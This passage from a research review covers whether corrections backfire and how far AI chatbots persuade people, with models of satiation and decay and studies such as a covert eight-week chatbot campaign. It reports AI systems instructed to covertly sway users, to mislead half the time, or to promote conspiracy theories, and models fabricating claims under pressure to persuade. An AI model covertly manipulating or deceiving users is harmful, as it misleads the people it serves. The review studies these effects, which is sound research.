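To tell whether corrections backfire, researchers need to know how often people come to believe a false claim more strongly when nobody corrects them. Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2022) measured this in *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability*, using 21 false claims. Some were politically charged, such as a claim about the cause of the gender pay gap, and others were trivial, such as the claim that the British spread Marmite consists mainly of meat. People rated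 their belief in each claim from 0 to 10. One group then read corrections and the other did not, and everyone rated the claims again three weeks later. The researchers counted how often someone's belief in a claim had risen by at least two points.

In the first experiment, with 388 people, belief in a claim rose in 13% of cases among people who had read corrections and in 24% of cases among people who had not. The corrections therefore roughly halved the rate. A second experiment, with 532 people, showed the same pattern. Neither experiment found that belief in any of the 21 claims rose significantly more often among people who had read corrections than among those who had not.

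Some claims appeared to backfire much more than others, with rates from 5% to 32% in the first experiment. Test-retest reliability, which is how closely the uncorrected people's second ratings matched their first, could explain much of this variation. The less reliable the claim, the more often it seemed to backfire, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.73 in the two experiments. Claims that people considered important or believed strongly at the outset did not backfire more often, although the theory of worldview backfire predicts that both would. Reliability can be low because people have no opinion about a claim, not only because the question was bad. For example, most Americans have probably never formed an opinion on what Marmite contains.

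Earlier research shows the same problem. In their 2020 review, Swire-Thompson and colleagues found that 37% of single-question measures had produced a backfire, compared with 8% of measures that combined several questions. Combining questions helps because random errors partly cancel out.

Studies that report backfire have also found it in an odd mix of groups. The review mentions Republicans with a strong interest in politics, politically knowledgeable supporters of Sarah Palin, and attentive right-wing participants. If a researcher tests twenty groups in which nothing happened, on average one will show a statistically significant effect. Extreme answers also tend to become milder when people are asked again, which can look like backfire. In a vaccine experiment with 315 adults, the people who had been most favourable to vaccines became less so after reading a correction in favour of vaccines.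 They were unlikely to rebel against such a message, and the researchers attributed the change to this tendency.

### A "backfire rate" from 2026

In *When Truth Misleads*, Müller and Holzinger (2026) argue that a correction can harden a false belief when the reader does not share the sender's standards of evidence. They placed people on a scale from distrust to trust in institutions and science, and called each person's position an "epistemic phase". Participants judged three claims, about 5G and health, urban trees and air quality, and mRNA vaccines. Some read a traditional fact-check, some read a "phase-aware" analysis of how different communities view the claim, and some read nothing.

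| What participants read | Before-and-after comparisons | Moved away from the truth | Average movement towards the truth (0–10 scale) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Traditional fact-check | 56 | 39.3% | −0.39 |
| Phase-aware analysis | 44 | 13.6% | 0.00 |
| Nothing | 58 | 25.9% | −0.14 |

The fact-checks could account for at most 13 points of the 39.3% that Müller and Holzinger emphasise, because about a quarter of the answers from people who had read nothing also moved away from the truth. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight even if every comparison were independent, which they were not, because each person judged several claims. The average changes in the three groups did not differ significantly either (p = 0.44).

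The participants were 45 students at one Austrian university. Only five were in the group that distrusts institutions, which is the group the theory is mainly about. On average, fact-checks did not change these five students' beliefs, and worked worst among the students who trusted institutions most. The paper nevertheless concludes that traditional fact-checking "reliably harms the sceptical". It also reports 158 comparisons, but 45 people judging three claims can supply at most 135.

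Students who read a fact-check of a true claim about mRNA vaccines moved 1.42 points away from the truth, compared with 0.20 points among those who read nothing. A gap of that size would seldom arise by chance in a single comparison, so the result deserves a larger test. But it rests on 39 answers about one of three claims, and on the false claim about 5G, the fact-check moved students a full point towards the truth.

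### Where people may still move away

Random error does not explain every report of backfire. The best-known exception is a 2018 experiment by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues, who paid American Twitter users to follow a bot for a month. It reposted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators and organisations on the other side of politics. Republicans who followed the liberal bot became more conservative than those in a control group, by an estimated 0.1 to 0.6 standard deviations depending on how closely they had followed it. Democrats who followed the conservative bot became slightly more liberal, but the change was not statistically significant.

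This study avoided several of the weaknesses described above because it had a randomly assigned control group, measured political views with a set of questions, and lasted a month. But the bot sent posts by well-known opponents rather than a neutral correction or a reasoned case, so Republicans saw which side held each view as well as why. Coppock excludes information about which side holds a view from his claim about parallel updating. The experiment is therefore evidence about a stream of messages from political opponents, and a chatbot with no party label may not provoke the same reaction.

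Hostility towards the sender does not seem to be enough to make people move away from an opinion. In 2016 the sociologist Károly Takács and colleagues tested this in two experiments in which people encountered the opinions of others. Participants did not move away from the opinions of people they disliked, or from opinions very different from their own. Many simulations still assume that people move away from the opinions of anyone they dislike. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of such models by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), lists "distancing" among the standard mechanisms of opinion change.

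*Generative AI for vaccine misbelief correction* (Lu, 2025) tested AI-written corrections of vaccine myths in a study of 1,435 American adults. Participants saw either a good generic correction, an AI-written correction tailored to extraverts, an AI-written correction tailored to people with pseudoscientific beliefs, or a message unrelated to vaccines. The correction for extraverts reduced belief in the myths about as well as the generic one. The correction for people with pseudoscientific beliefs did not work as well, and in some cases it reinforced negative attitudes among those who held such beliefs strongly.

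Later writers have overstated this result. Xi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Persuasion Through Conversational AI*, cite it as showing that AI corrections reinforced people's pseudoscientific beliefs. Lu reported that negative attitudes hardened among people who held such beliefs, not that the beliefs grew stronger. The effect appeared only in a subgroup, as most reported backfires do. Participants also read a fixed message, so the AI could not respond to their objections.

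In conversations, sceptics seem more likely to keep their views than to become more opposed. Xi and colleagues had 813 people in China talk about genetically modified food with a chatbot built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. Average attitudes became more favourable with all four versions of the chatbot, but the people who had seen the most risk changed little. Corrections tailored to a person's false belief do not generally backfire either. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* reports an experiment with 375 people who held firm misconceptions about psychology. Discussing their own misconception with an AI reduced their belief in it more than a textbook-style refutation did.

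### Resenting the messenger

A user can be annoyed by a chatbot and call it biased, yet still believe its claim a little more than before. If researchers ask only whether she liked the conversation, her irritation will look like backfire. People can also believe a claim less without thinking less of the person who made it, as Trump's supporters did when they accepted the corrections. Researchers therefore need to ask about the claim and its source separately.

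Some people also use the word "backfire" for side effects in which nobody moves away from the message. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested short videos that explained common manipulation techniques. Afterwards, viewers were slightly worse at recognising that harmless content was harmless, and slightly more willing to share some of the manipulative content. *From emergence to amplification*, a 2026 review, cites research in which fact-checks made people more suspicious of all information, true or false. These effects may matter as much as people moving away from the message, but a rule for how people update their belief in a single claim does not describe them.

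Resentment can still affect later beliefs by lowering trust in the source. A user who merely distrusts a chatbot should ignore its next message. To move away from the chatbot's claim, she would have to think it more likely to argue for false claims than for true ones. Suppose she thinks it would make a given argument with probability 0.4 if the claim were true and 0.6 if it were false. Under Bayes' rule, that likelihood ratio of 0.67 means she should lower her belief from 0.20 to 0.14 after reading the message. Müller and Holzinger describe people who reason this way, taking agreement among newspapers, governments and universities as a sign that something is wrong.

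Distrust this extreme would fit the hints of backfire among the sceptical readers in Prike and colleagues' study and the Republicans in Bail's. It would also explain why ordinary corrections seldom backfire, since most people who dislike a source still don't think it is wrong more often than chance.

### How large could an unseen backfire be?

The experiments are strong evidence that corrections do not normally make a large group, such as conservatives, believe a falsehood more. They are much weaker evidence about whether corrections have that effect on a small minority whom nobody has identified.

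If a message moves 90% of people 0.1 SD in the intended direction, the typical effect of an article or video in Coppock's work, and moves the other 10% 0.5 SD the wrong way, the average effect is 0.9 × 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.04 SD. That average makes the message look weak but not harmful. It would fall to zero only if the minority moved 0.9 SD the wrong way, which is far more than a normal message moves anyone.

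The spread of answers would not reveal the minority either. If their initial opinions resembled everyone else's, the message would increase the standard deviation of the answers by less than 2%, and researchers would need more than 30,000 people in each group to detect that reliably.

Backfire is much easier to find when researchers have a good guess about who is prone to it. Plausible candidates are people who see the sender as a political enemy and people who suspect that the correction itself is a trick. In an experiment with 5,000 participants, a group that makes up a tenth of the sample has 250 people who see the message and 250 who do not, which is usually enough to detect a backfire of about 0.25 SD. With 1,000 participants, the backfire would have to be about 0.56 SD to be detected as reliably.

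Most of these experiments also used a single correction. A backfire of 0.02 SD per message is too small for any of them to detect, even in a group that the researchers had chosen in advance. If the effects of successive messages add together, thirty messages would produce a backfire of 0.6 SD, about as large as the highest estimate for Bail's Republicans.

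## Do repeated AI messages add up, level off or fade?

Thirty messages that each move someone by 0.02 SD would produce a change of 0.6 SD if their effects added up fully, but they probably don't. Later arguments usually persuade less than earlier ones, and most of a conversation's effect is gone within a few months. Researchers have rarely given the same people several persuasive conversations on one subject, so how much a long campaign could achieve is still uncertain. Hackenburg and colleagues list this as something future studies should test.

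### Four reasons an effect stops growing

People use the word "saturation" for four things. Suppose a woman talks once a week with a chatbot that supports a universal basic income. The tenth argument in a conversation may add less than the first. The tenth conversation may also add less than the first, even if the chatbot has new arguments each time. Both are forms of satiation. Between conversations, her opinion may decay, drifting back towards where it started. And across a population, average support may stop rising because the chatbot has already persuaded everyone it can.

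These limits look alike until the conversations stop. After that, her opinion will stay where it is if satiation ended the growth, but fall back if decay ended it by cancelling each week's gain. If the chatbot has already persuaded everyone it can, neither a break nor more arguments will raise the average opinion.

### What weekly contact leads to

A short formula can combine satiation and decay. Let E be the effect of the first conversation. The satiation rate, s, is the share by which each conversation is weaker than the one before it. The decay rate, f, is the share of the accumulated effect that fades in a week. Then:

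effect after conversation n = (1 − f) × effect after conversation n−1 + E × (1 − s)^(n−1)

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation about a basic income moved people by 0.36 SD, which gives a value for E. In an earlier test on the same chatbot, an effect of 0.168 SD shrank to 0.101 after three weeks, a decay rate of about 16% a week. There is no good estimate of the satiation rate for conversations with AI, so the table uses either zero or one half.

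| Assumption | After 1 conversation | After 3 | After 8 | After 52 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No satiation, no decay | 0.36 SD | 1.08 | 2.88 | 18.72 |
| Decay only | 0.36 SD | 0.92 | 1.69 | 2.25 |
| Satiation only | 0.36 SD | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decay and lasting satiation | 0.36 SD | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Decay and satiation that wears off | 0.36 SD | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

If the effects of repeated messages added up without levelling off or fading, the total would soon become impossibly large. One open conversation shifted people by 0.49 points, and eight shifts of that size would take them almost from one end of the five-point scale to the other.

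If decay were the only limit, repeated conversations could still have a very large effect. The effect would level off at E/f, or 2.25 SD, where each week's loss equals each week's gain. Decay therefore does little to constrain a sender who can keep the conversations going.

With decay and lasting satiation, the effect peaks at the third conversation and then shrinks, even though the woman still talks to the chatbot every week, because each new conversation is too weak to replace what has faded. This result assumes that the arguments never regain their force. In the bottom row they do, because each conversation closes half the gap between the current effect and a maximum of 0.72 SD, so the more her opinion has drifted back, the more the next conversation moves it. After a year, the predicted effect is zero with lasting satiation and 0.62 SD in the bottom row. The two versions would give identical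 results if nothing decayed, so researchers can't distinguish them with an experiment that lasts an afternoon.

### Later arguments in the same conversation

Within a conversation, each additional claim seems to persuade people less. Hackenburg and colleagues found that an AI's effect rises with the logarithm of the number of factual claims it makes, so each doubling adds about the same amount. With no limit on how much it could write, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation and moved people by about 14 percentage points. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a human debater, it made about 12 claims and moved people by about 10 points. That works out to roughly 0.8 points per claim for the first dozen and less than 0.2 for each of the next 25.

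The restricted AI also replied more slowly, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restriction. But the shape of the curve matters for forecasts, because logarithmic growth slows without reaching a ceiling, whereas the total effect levels off if each message has half the weight of the one before.

*When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025) tracked how far people accepted a persuader's case after each of five turns. In the control condition, acceptance rose significantly after the first turn, but not between the third and fourth turns or between the fourth and fifth. Five turns are too few to show whether acceptance had stopped rising or was only rising more slowly.

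Repeating the same message can eventually make it less persuasive. In the classic experiments by the psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty (1979), students heard a message one, three or five times in a row, and their agreement first rose and then fell. According to *Repeated Messages*, a university summary of the work, students raised fewer objections after moderate repetition, then more as it continued. The number of arguments they remembered was almost unrelated to how much their attitudes changed, so they were not simply learning the content better. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions give people time to see the force of an argument, but further repetition makes them bored or resentful at being pushed, so they attack it.

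This decline is not necessarily backfire, because people who hear a message five times may be less persuaded than people who hear it three times but still more favourable than people who never hear it.

Later research complicates the explanation. Claypool and colleagues (2004) describe experiments in which people examined a repeated message less analytically than a new one. A bored listener might therefore argue back or stop checking what she hears. Chatbots also seldom repeat themselves word for word. New wording might delay boredom, but it gives a careful listener no new evidence.

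### Later conversations with the same AI

An AI can lose influence over several exchanges because people learn that it is unreliable. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) report the best-known example in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Other researchers often cite the paper under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, who led an earlier version. Participants answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. While they decided, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade them to choose a particular answer, which was wrong about half the time. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

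Participants gave the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead, but its success rate fell by about one point per question while the humans' stayed level. By the tenth question, its lead had shrunk to about 4 points. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3's success rate fell by 0.8 points per question.

Claude's success rate fell by 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, and did not fall significantly when it argued for right ones. Every question was about something different, so participants could not have tired of hearing about one claim. Some participants stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Claude's success rate was 72.6% before this happened and 60.5% afterwards. Human persuaders' success rate barely fell in the same situation.

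The likeliest explanation is that people came to trust the source less, though the researchers tested this only after seeing the results. The models also used the same rhetorical patterns more often than the humans did, which may have made them easier to recognize. Either way, Claude was instructed to mislead people half the time, so a chatbot that is usually right could instead gain trust over the same ten questions.

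In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers asked 992 people to seek relationship advice from a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days. One version of the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another had a profile of the user from a survey, and a third had no personal information. With all three, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, rated it as more competent and useful, and became more willing to take its advice.

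Personalisation had little to do with this. People grew closer to the impersonal chatbot just as fast as to the personalised ones. After the first day, its users were also more willing to take its advice than users of the personalised chatbots were, though those whose chatbot had a survey profile then caught up somewhat.

If growing trust makes people give later messages more weight, the effect is the opposite of satiation, and the satiation rate in the formula could even be negative. But Akbulut and colleagues measured how willing people were to follow advice, not how far they changed their beliefs. They also had no control group without a chatbot, and they fitted straight lines to the five days of data, which cannot show whether the growth was slowing.

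*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) followed people for four weeks as they judged possible misinformation with and without a chatbot's help. The chatbot's effect during conversations may have grown, while people's accuracy without it fell. Even at the start of a session, before any help, accuracy dropped by about 3.5 percentage points from one session to the next. An effect measured against a falling baseline can grow even if the chatbot has not become more persuasive.

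### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez and colleagues came closer than anyone else to testing repeated AI persuasion in ordinary use. They recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them a custom-built chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, when people had got used to it, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot covertly argued against their existing view of a universal basic income for eight weeks.
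- For 1,106 people, it had no such instruction.
- For 632 people, it also had no such instruction, but at the end they had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject with a separate chatbot.

The covert instruction let the chatbot make its case in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only where the subject came up naturally. All participants earned money for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

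| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covert persuasion, whole group | 0.034 SD | 0.000 to 0.069 |
| Covert persuasion, people it reached (estimate) | 0.068 SD | 0.000 to 0.136 |
| One open conversation | 0.36 SD | 0.305 to 0.412 |

If the question about $1,500 a month had been a ballot measure, covert persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

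The covert group received very little persuasion. The chatbot mentioned a basic income in about 3.4% of their conversations, and after five weeks only a third of them had come across the subject. The researchers then added an economic news story and some suggested topics to everyone's version of the chatbot, which raised that share to 60% by the end. Only 44% of the group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side rather than just mentioning the policy, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks.

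The covert instruction raised the share of survey respondents who heard the assigned argument by 51 percentage points, so Velez and colleagues divided 0.034 by 0.51 to estimate the argument's effect on the people it reached. This assumes that the instruction had no effect on anyone who never heard the argument.

Seven weekly surveys showed no sign of a build-up. The difference between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, was never distinguishable from zero and had no clear upward trend. The researchers also used people's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of people predicted to give it the most chances averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, against 0.78 in the third predicted to give it the fewest, but their opinions moved no further.

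### What the small effect rules out

These results are strong evidence against the simplest kind of accumulation, in which every covert conversation works as well as an open one and the effects add up. In that case, 1.2 conversations would have moved the group by 0.43 SD, more than ten times the observed shift.

These results are not evidence that people had satiated, because a weak message would have produced the same results. If the effect is proportional to the number of words about the policy (a median of 54 in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one), one covert conversation would have an effect of 0.09 SD, and 1.2 of them would have an effect of 0.11 SD. If half of them took place in the first five weeks and half in the last three, a decay rate of 16% a week would leave about 0.06 SD at the end. Even without any satiation, that is within the margin of error of the measured effect.

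Comparing people with many and few openings doesn't show whether the effects add up either. Dividing the measured effect evenly over 1.2 conversations gives about 0.03 SD per conversation. People in the top third had about one more conversation than those in the bottom third, so if the effects add up steadily, they should have moved about 0.03 SD further. The margin of error allows a difference of up to roughly 0.08 SD, so the comparison could have missed an accumulation this small.

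Satiation was also unlikely to show up, because people who heard the assigned argument at all heard it in fewer than three conversations on average over eight weeks. Researchers would have to give people ten conversations to find out whether the tenth persuades less than the first.

### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divides persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means encountering it and taking it in, and then accept it. The chance of persuading her is the chance that she receives the message multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once she has received it.

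People who are more likely to receive a message are often less likely to accept it. Suppose someone who follows politics closely has a 0.9 chance of receiving a message but only a 0.1 chance of accepting it, because she already knows the objections. Someone who ignores politics may have the reverse chances. Each then has a 0.09 chance of being persuaded. Someone with a moderate interest in politics and a 0.5 chance at each step has a 0.25 chance, so she is the easiest of the three to persuade.

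In a typical AI persuasion experiment, everyone receives the message because the researchers pay them to discuss it. Velez and colleagues used Zaller's distinction between receiving a message and accepting it to explain why their covert chatbot did so much worse. Many people never received its message, and a passing remark did little to persuade those who did. The researchers had chosen basic income as the topic partly because jobs and money come up so often. Economic problems appeared in 1.8% of conversations on their platform and abortion in only 0.04%, so a covert campaign about abortion would have had far fewer chances to raise the subject.

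Raising the subject more often would expose more people to the message, but they might also notice the attempt to persuade them. People in the covert group were already 0.13 SD more inclined than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were also 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it, although they had not used it detectably less during the experiment.

The distinction also matters when researchers interpret a rising average. The share of the covert group that had encountered the subject nearly doubled in the last three weeks. If opinion had shifted then, researchers might have mistaken the shift for the accumulated effect of many messages, when many people in the group were hearing the argument for the first time.

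### How quickly the effects fade

The best record of decay comes from the earlier test by Velez and colleagues. For about a week, they paid people to discuss social media and mental health with a chatbot that either argued social media is good for mental health or gave a balanced account. They asked participants for their opinions during the test and over the following nine weeks. The table compares the effects with a constant decay rate of 16% a week. It starts from 0.173 SD rather than 0.168 because the researchers standardised the answers slightly differently for this series.

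| Weeks after the first survey | Measured effect (SD) | With 16% decay a week (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.173 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.062 | 0.072 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.036 |

Each measurement has a standard error of about 0.04 SD, so a constant rate of decay fits well enough over nine weeks. At that rate, 47% of an effect would remain after a month, somewhat more than the 36% to 42% that *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports for GPT-4o.

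The constant rate of fading does not hold over longer periods. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, mostly about ten months after the conversation, about 15% of the AI's effect remained. The constant rate would have left less than 0.1%. The margin of error is wide, but its lower end is still 3% of the original effect. Part of the change apparently fades within weeks while the rest lasts much longer. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In a separate experiment on giving to charity, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new donation after four and a half months.

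Even if only a small part of each conversation's effect lasts, that part could dominate a long forecast. Suppose 15% of the effect never fades and the rest fades at 16% a week, with no satiation. Weekly conversations would then produce an effect of 4.7 SD after a year, compared with 2.25 SD if everything faded. Neither figure is realistic, but the lasting part would keep growing as long as the conversations continued. It is unknown whether lasting effects add up from one conversation to the next.

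In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large 14 days later. Intellectual humility is a general attitude, so it may last longer than an opinion on a policy. But the data are also compatible with a loss of up to half the effect, so they don't rule out a decay rate of 16% a week, which would have removed only 29% in that time.

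Decay may also have affected the main result of the field experiment. The covert effect was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations offered an opening for the covert argument within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the last seven days. Decay would produce this pattern, but people who discussed money or work the day before a survey may differ from the rest. Nobody knows how long the effect of the open conversation lasted. Velez and colleagues planned a follow-up survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small.

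### People who cannot be moved

The average change in belief can also level off because only some people are open to persuasion. If 40% of a population could move by at most 1 SD and the rest could not move at all, the average change could never exceed 0.4 SD, however many conversations took place. A researcher who looked only at averages might conclude that everyone had been persuaded as far as they could be, when most people had never moved.

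Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* that such a limit exists. They analysed the Talk2AI conversations, in which each participant discussed a single topic, such as climate change, with the same chatbot once a week. People who began with strong convictions seldom lost them. Those who trusted AI more, or who were more agreeable or extraverted, reported that the conversations had changed their opinions more.

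The study's title is stronger than its evidence. Every participant talked to an AI, so the researchers could not compare them with people who hadn't. The researchers relied on participants' own reports of how much their views had changed, the same weak measure that misled readers of the death penalty experiment. The website also offered participants ready-made ways to challenge the chatbot early in each conversation, which may have made them harder to persuade.

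With a determined persuader, the limit may be much higher. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% of participants who initially opposed the AI's position supported it after one conversation. No one has tested whether a second conversation would persuade some of the other 52% or only strengthen the support of people who had already changed sides.

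## What do conversations with AI show about why people change their minds?

In the large experiments on AI dialogue, people changed their minds mainly in response to apparent evidence. The more factual claims an AI made, the more their views shifted, and false claims seemed to work about as well as true ones. People did little to discount the AI's claims as those of a persuader until someone told them what it was trying to do. Most participants therefore resembled the naive user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation, who assumes her chatbot is impartial.

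### More claims, more persuasion

The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy, talked with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers varied the models' training and instructions, compared the results with a control group, and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

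Post-training, the further training a model receives after learning from a large body of text, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and giving the model better instructions raised it by as much as 27%. In one form of post-training, a second model predicted how far each of at least 12 possible replies would shift the person's opinion, and the chatbot sent the most promising one. Personal information about the person helped much less, adding 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5 points on a 100-point scale.

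Models moved people by 10.6 points when researchers told them to use facts and evidence, 27% more than the 8.3 points when they were told only to be as persuasive as they could. They moved people by less than 8.3 points when they had to appeal to the listener's moral values or use deep canvassing, a technique in which campaigners ask about people's own experiences and listen without judging.

On average, each additional factual claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion. The researchers assigned the strategies at random but not the number of claims, so something else about fact-filled replies, such as their length, could explain part of the link. Researchers led by Hause Lin tested the effect of facts more directly in experiments during elections in Canada and Poland. PsyPost reports that chatbots lost more than half their persuasive power when the researchers stopped them from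 using facts and evidence.

### Why the experts lost

Hackenburg and colleagues collected 18,978 conversations in which an AI or a person tried to change someone's mind. In a control group, an AI chatted about something neutral instead. The human persuaders included 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 online workers, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions), and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best persuaders in these groups could win up to £1,000.

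Ordinary online workers moved opinions by 4.7 points, canvassers by 6.9, the tournament's top performers by 7.2 and debaters by 8.3. The AI beat each group by 4.6 to 8.2 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters made 54% more factual claims afterwards, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could have been due to chance. The AI still led by 4.1 points.

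The AI's lead over coached debaters disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues made it keep to a similar length and speed. The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words in under a second. With these limits, the difference between them was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. The AI's conversations had almost as many turns as before, but it made about 12 factual claims in each instead of 37.

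People's ratings of the AI support the same explanation. With the restrictions, their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both fell by about 12 points out of 100. Their ratings of enjoyment and feeling understood fell by little more than half as much. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, so special respect for machines is unlikely to explain the AI's lead, although some participants may have guessed.

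Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to the listener, or people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. A Bayesian who knew that the AI could produce 37 claims for either side would be wrong to treat the number as evidence of which side was right.

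If people were adding up independent claims of equal strength, three times as many claims would move them three times as far in log-odds. For someone who starts at 50 on the agreement scale, a shift of 10 points is a change of 0.41 in log-odds and a shift of 14 points is 0.58, so tripling the claims increased the movement by only about 40%. People may have ignored quantity, as the participants in the card experiments did, or they may have noticed that many of the claims overlapped. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because nobody knows how much evidence each claim provided.

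### Tailored messages and active listeners

Some well-known theories of persuasion predict that other factors matter more. According to one, a message works better when the persuader adapts it to the listener's traits and values. According to another, the Elaboration Likelihood Model, people change their minds more, and for longer, when they think hard about an argument.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested both with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's view of immigration or of teachers expressing political views in class. It did so in one of four ways:

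- a single general message
- a single message based on the person's characteristics and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which encouraged people to find their own reasons to change

Argyle and colleagues predicted that persuasion would increase in that order, but it didn't. All four approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of 2 points. People who moved toward their opponents' position did not usually become more respectful of them.

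The finding about tailoring fits the British study, where personal information helped only a little, but the finding about conversation does not. In that study, conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 2.9 and 3.6 points more persuasive than 200-word messages from the same models. The results may differ because Argyle and colleagues kept the content of the arguments similar across their four approaches. If so, conversation may persuade mainly because it lets the AI give more information. But the studies also used different models and topics, which could explain the disagreement too.

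The weak results for both theories don't support the idea that people reject unwelcome facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions shifted people's views by an estimated 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points among those who had disagreed with the policy. Opponents had more room to move, but biased assimilation predicts that they would move less. Their shift towards the AI's position fits parallel updating much better.

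### Does it matter whether the claims are true?

The methods that made AI more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a chatbot pushed to make more and more claims eventually runs out of true ones and starts making things up, according to AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

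The fabricated claims do not seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers explicitly told a version of Meta's Llama model to fabricate information, it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But listeners in the expert comparison also could hardly tell when a persuader was making false claims. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

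*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested directly whether truth has an advantage. The January version had three experiments, and a July revision added a fourth, for a total of 3,996 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued either for or against it. A separate fact-check found that about nine in ten of the theories were false.

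| Model and instructions | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, using only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy rule, arguing for the truth did not consistently change people's beliefs more on average than arguing for a falsehood, but it did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. Participants rated the AI about equally unbiased in both cases.

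People seem to have given each claim a little weight rather than accepting everything they heard, and to have given false claims about as much weight as true ones. Belief in the first experiment started at an average of 55. If one person's belief had changed as the average did, a conversation in favour of the theory would have multiplied the odds she gave it by about 1.8, and a conversation against it would have divided them by about 1.6. Each conversation contained about 13 checkable claims that bore on the theory. Spread evenly over those claims, the change amounts to a likelihood ratio of only about 1.04 or 1.05 per claim.

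The accuracy rule reduced the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds. In about 15% of those conversations, the AI did not really argue for the theory, often because setting out the facts led it to argue against it, and belief fell by 14.4 points. In the rest, it argued for the theory but had only 64% of the effect of standard GPT-4o. By these figures, weaker arguments account for a little over half of the reduction, and the conversations in which the AI did not really argue for the theory account for the remainder. The model could still mislead people by choosing true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice called paltering.

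Requiring an AI to be accurate probably helps most when nearly all the good evidence is on one side, as it is on whether the moon landing was faked. On a question such as whether to raise a tax, an AI can find plenty of accurate claims to support either answer.

The accuracy of newer models also depends on their developers. When instructed to promote conspiracy theories, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them instead, so people assigned to hear the case for a theory ended up believing it 14 points less.

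### What a correction can undo

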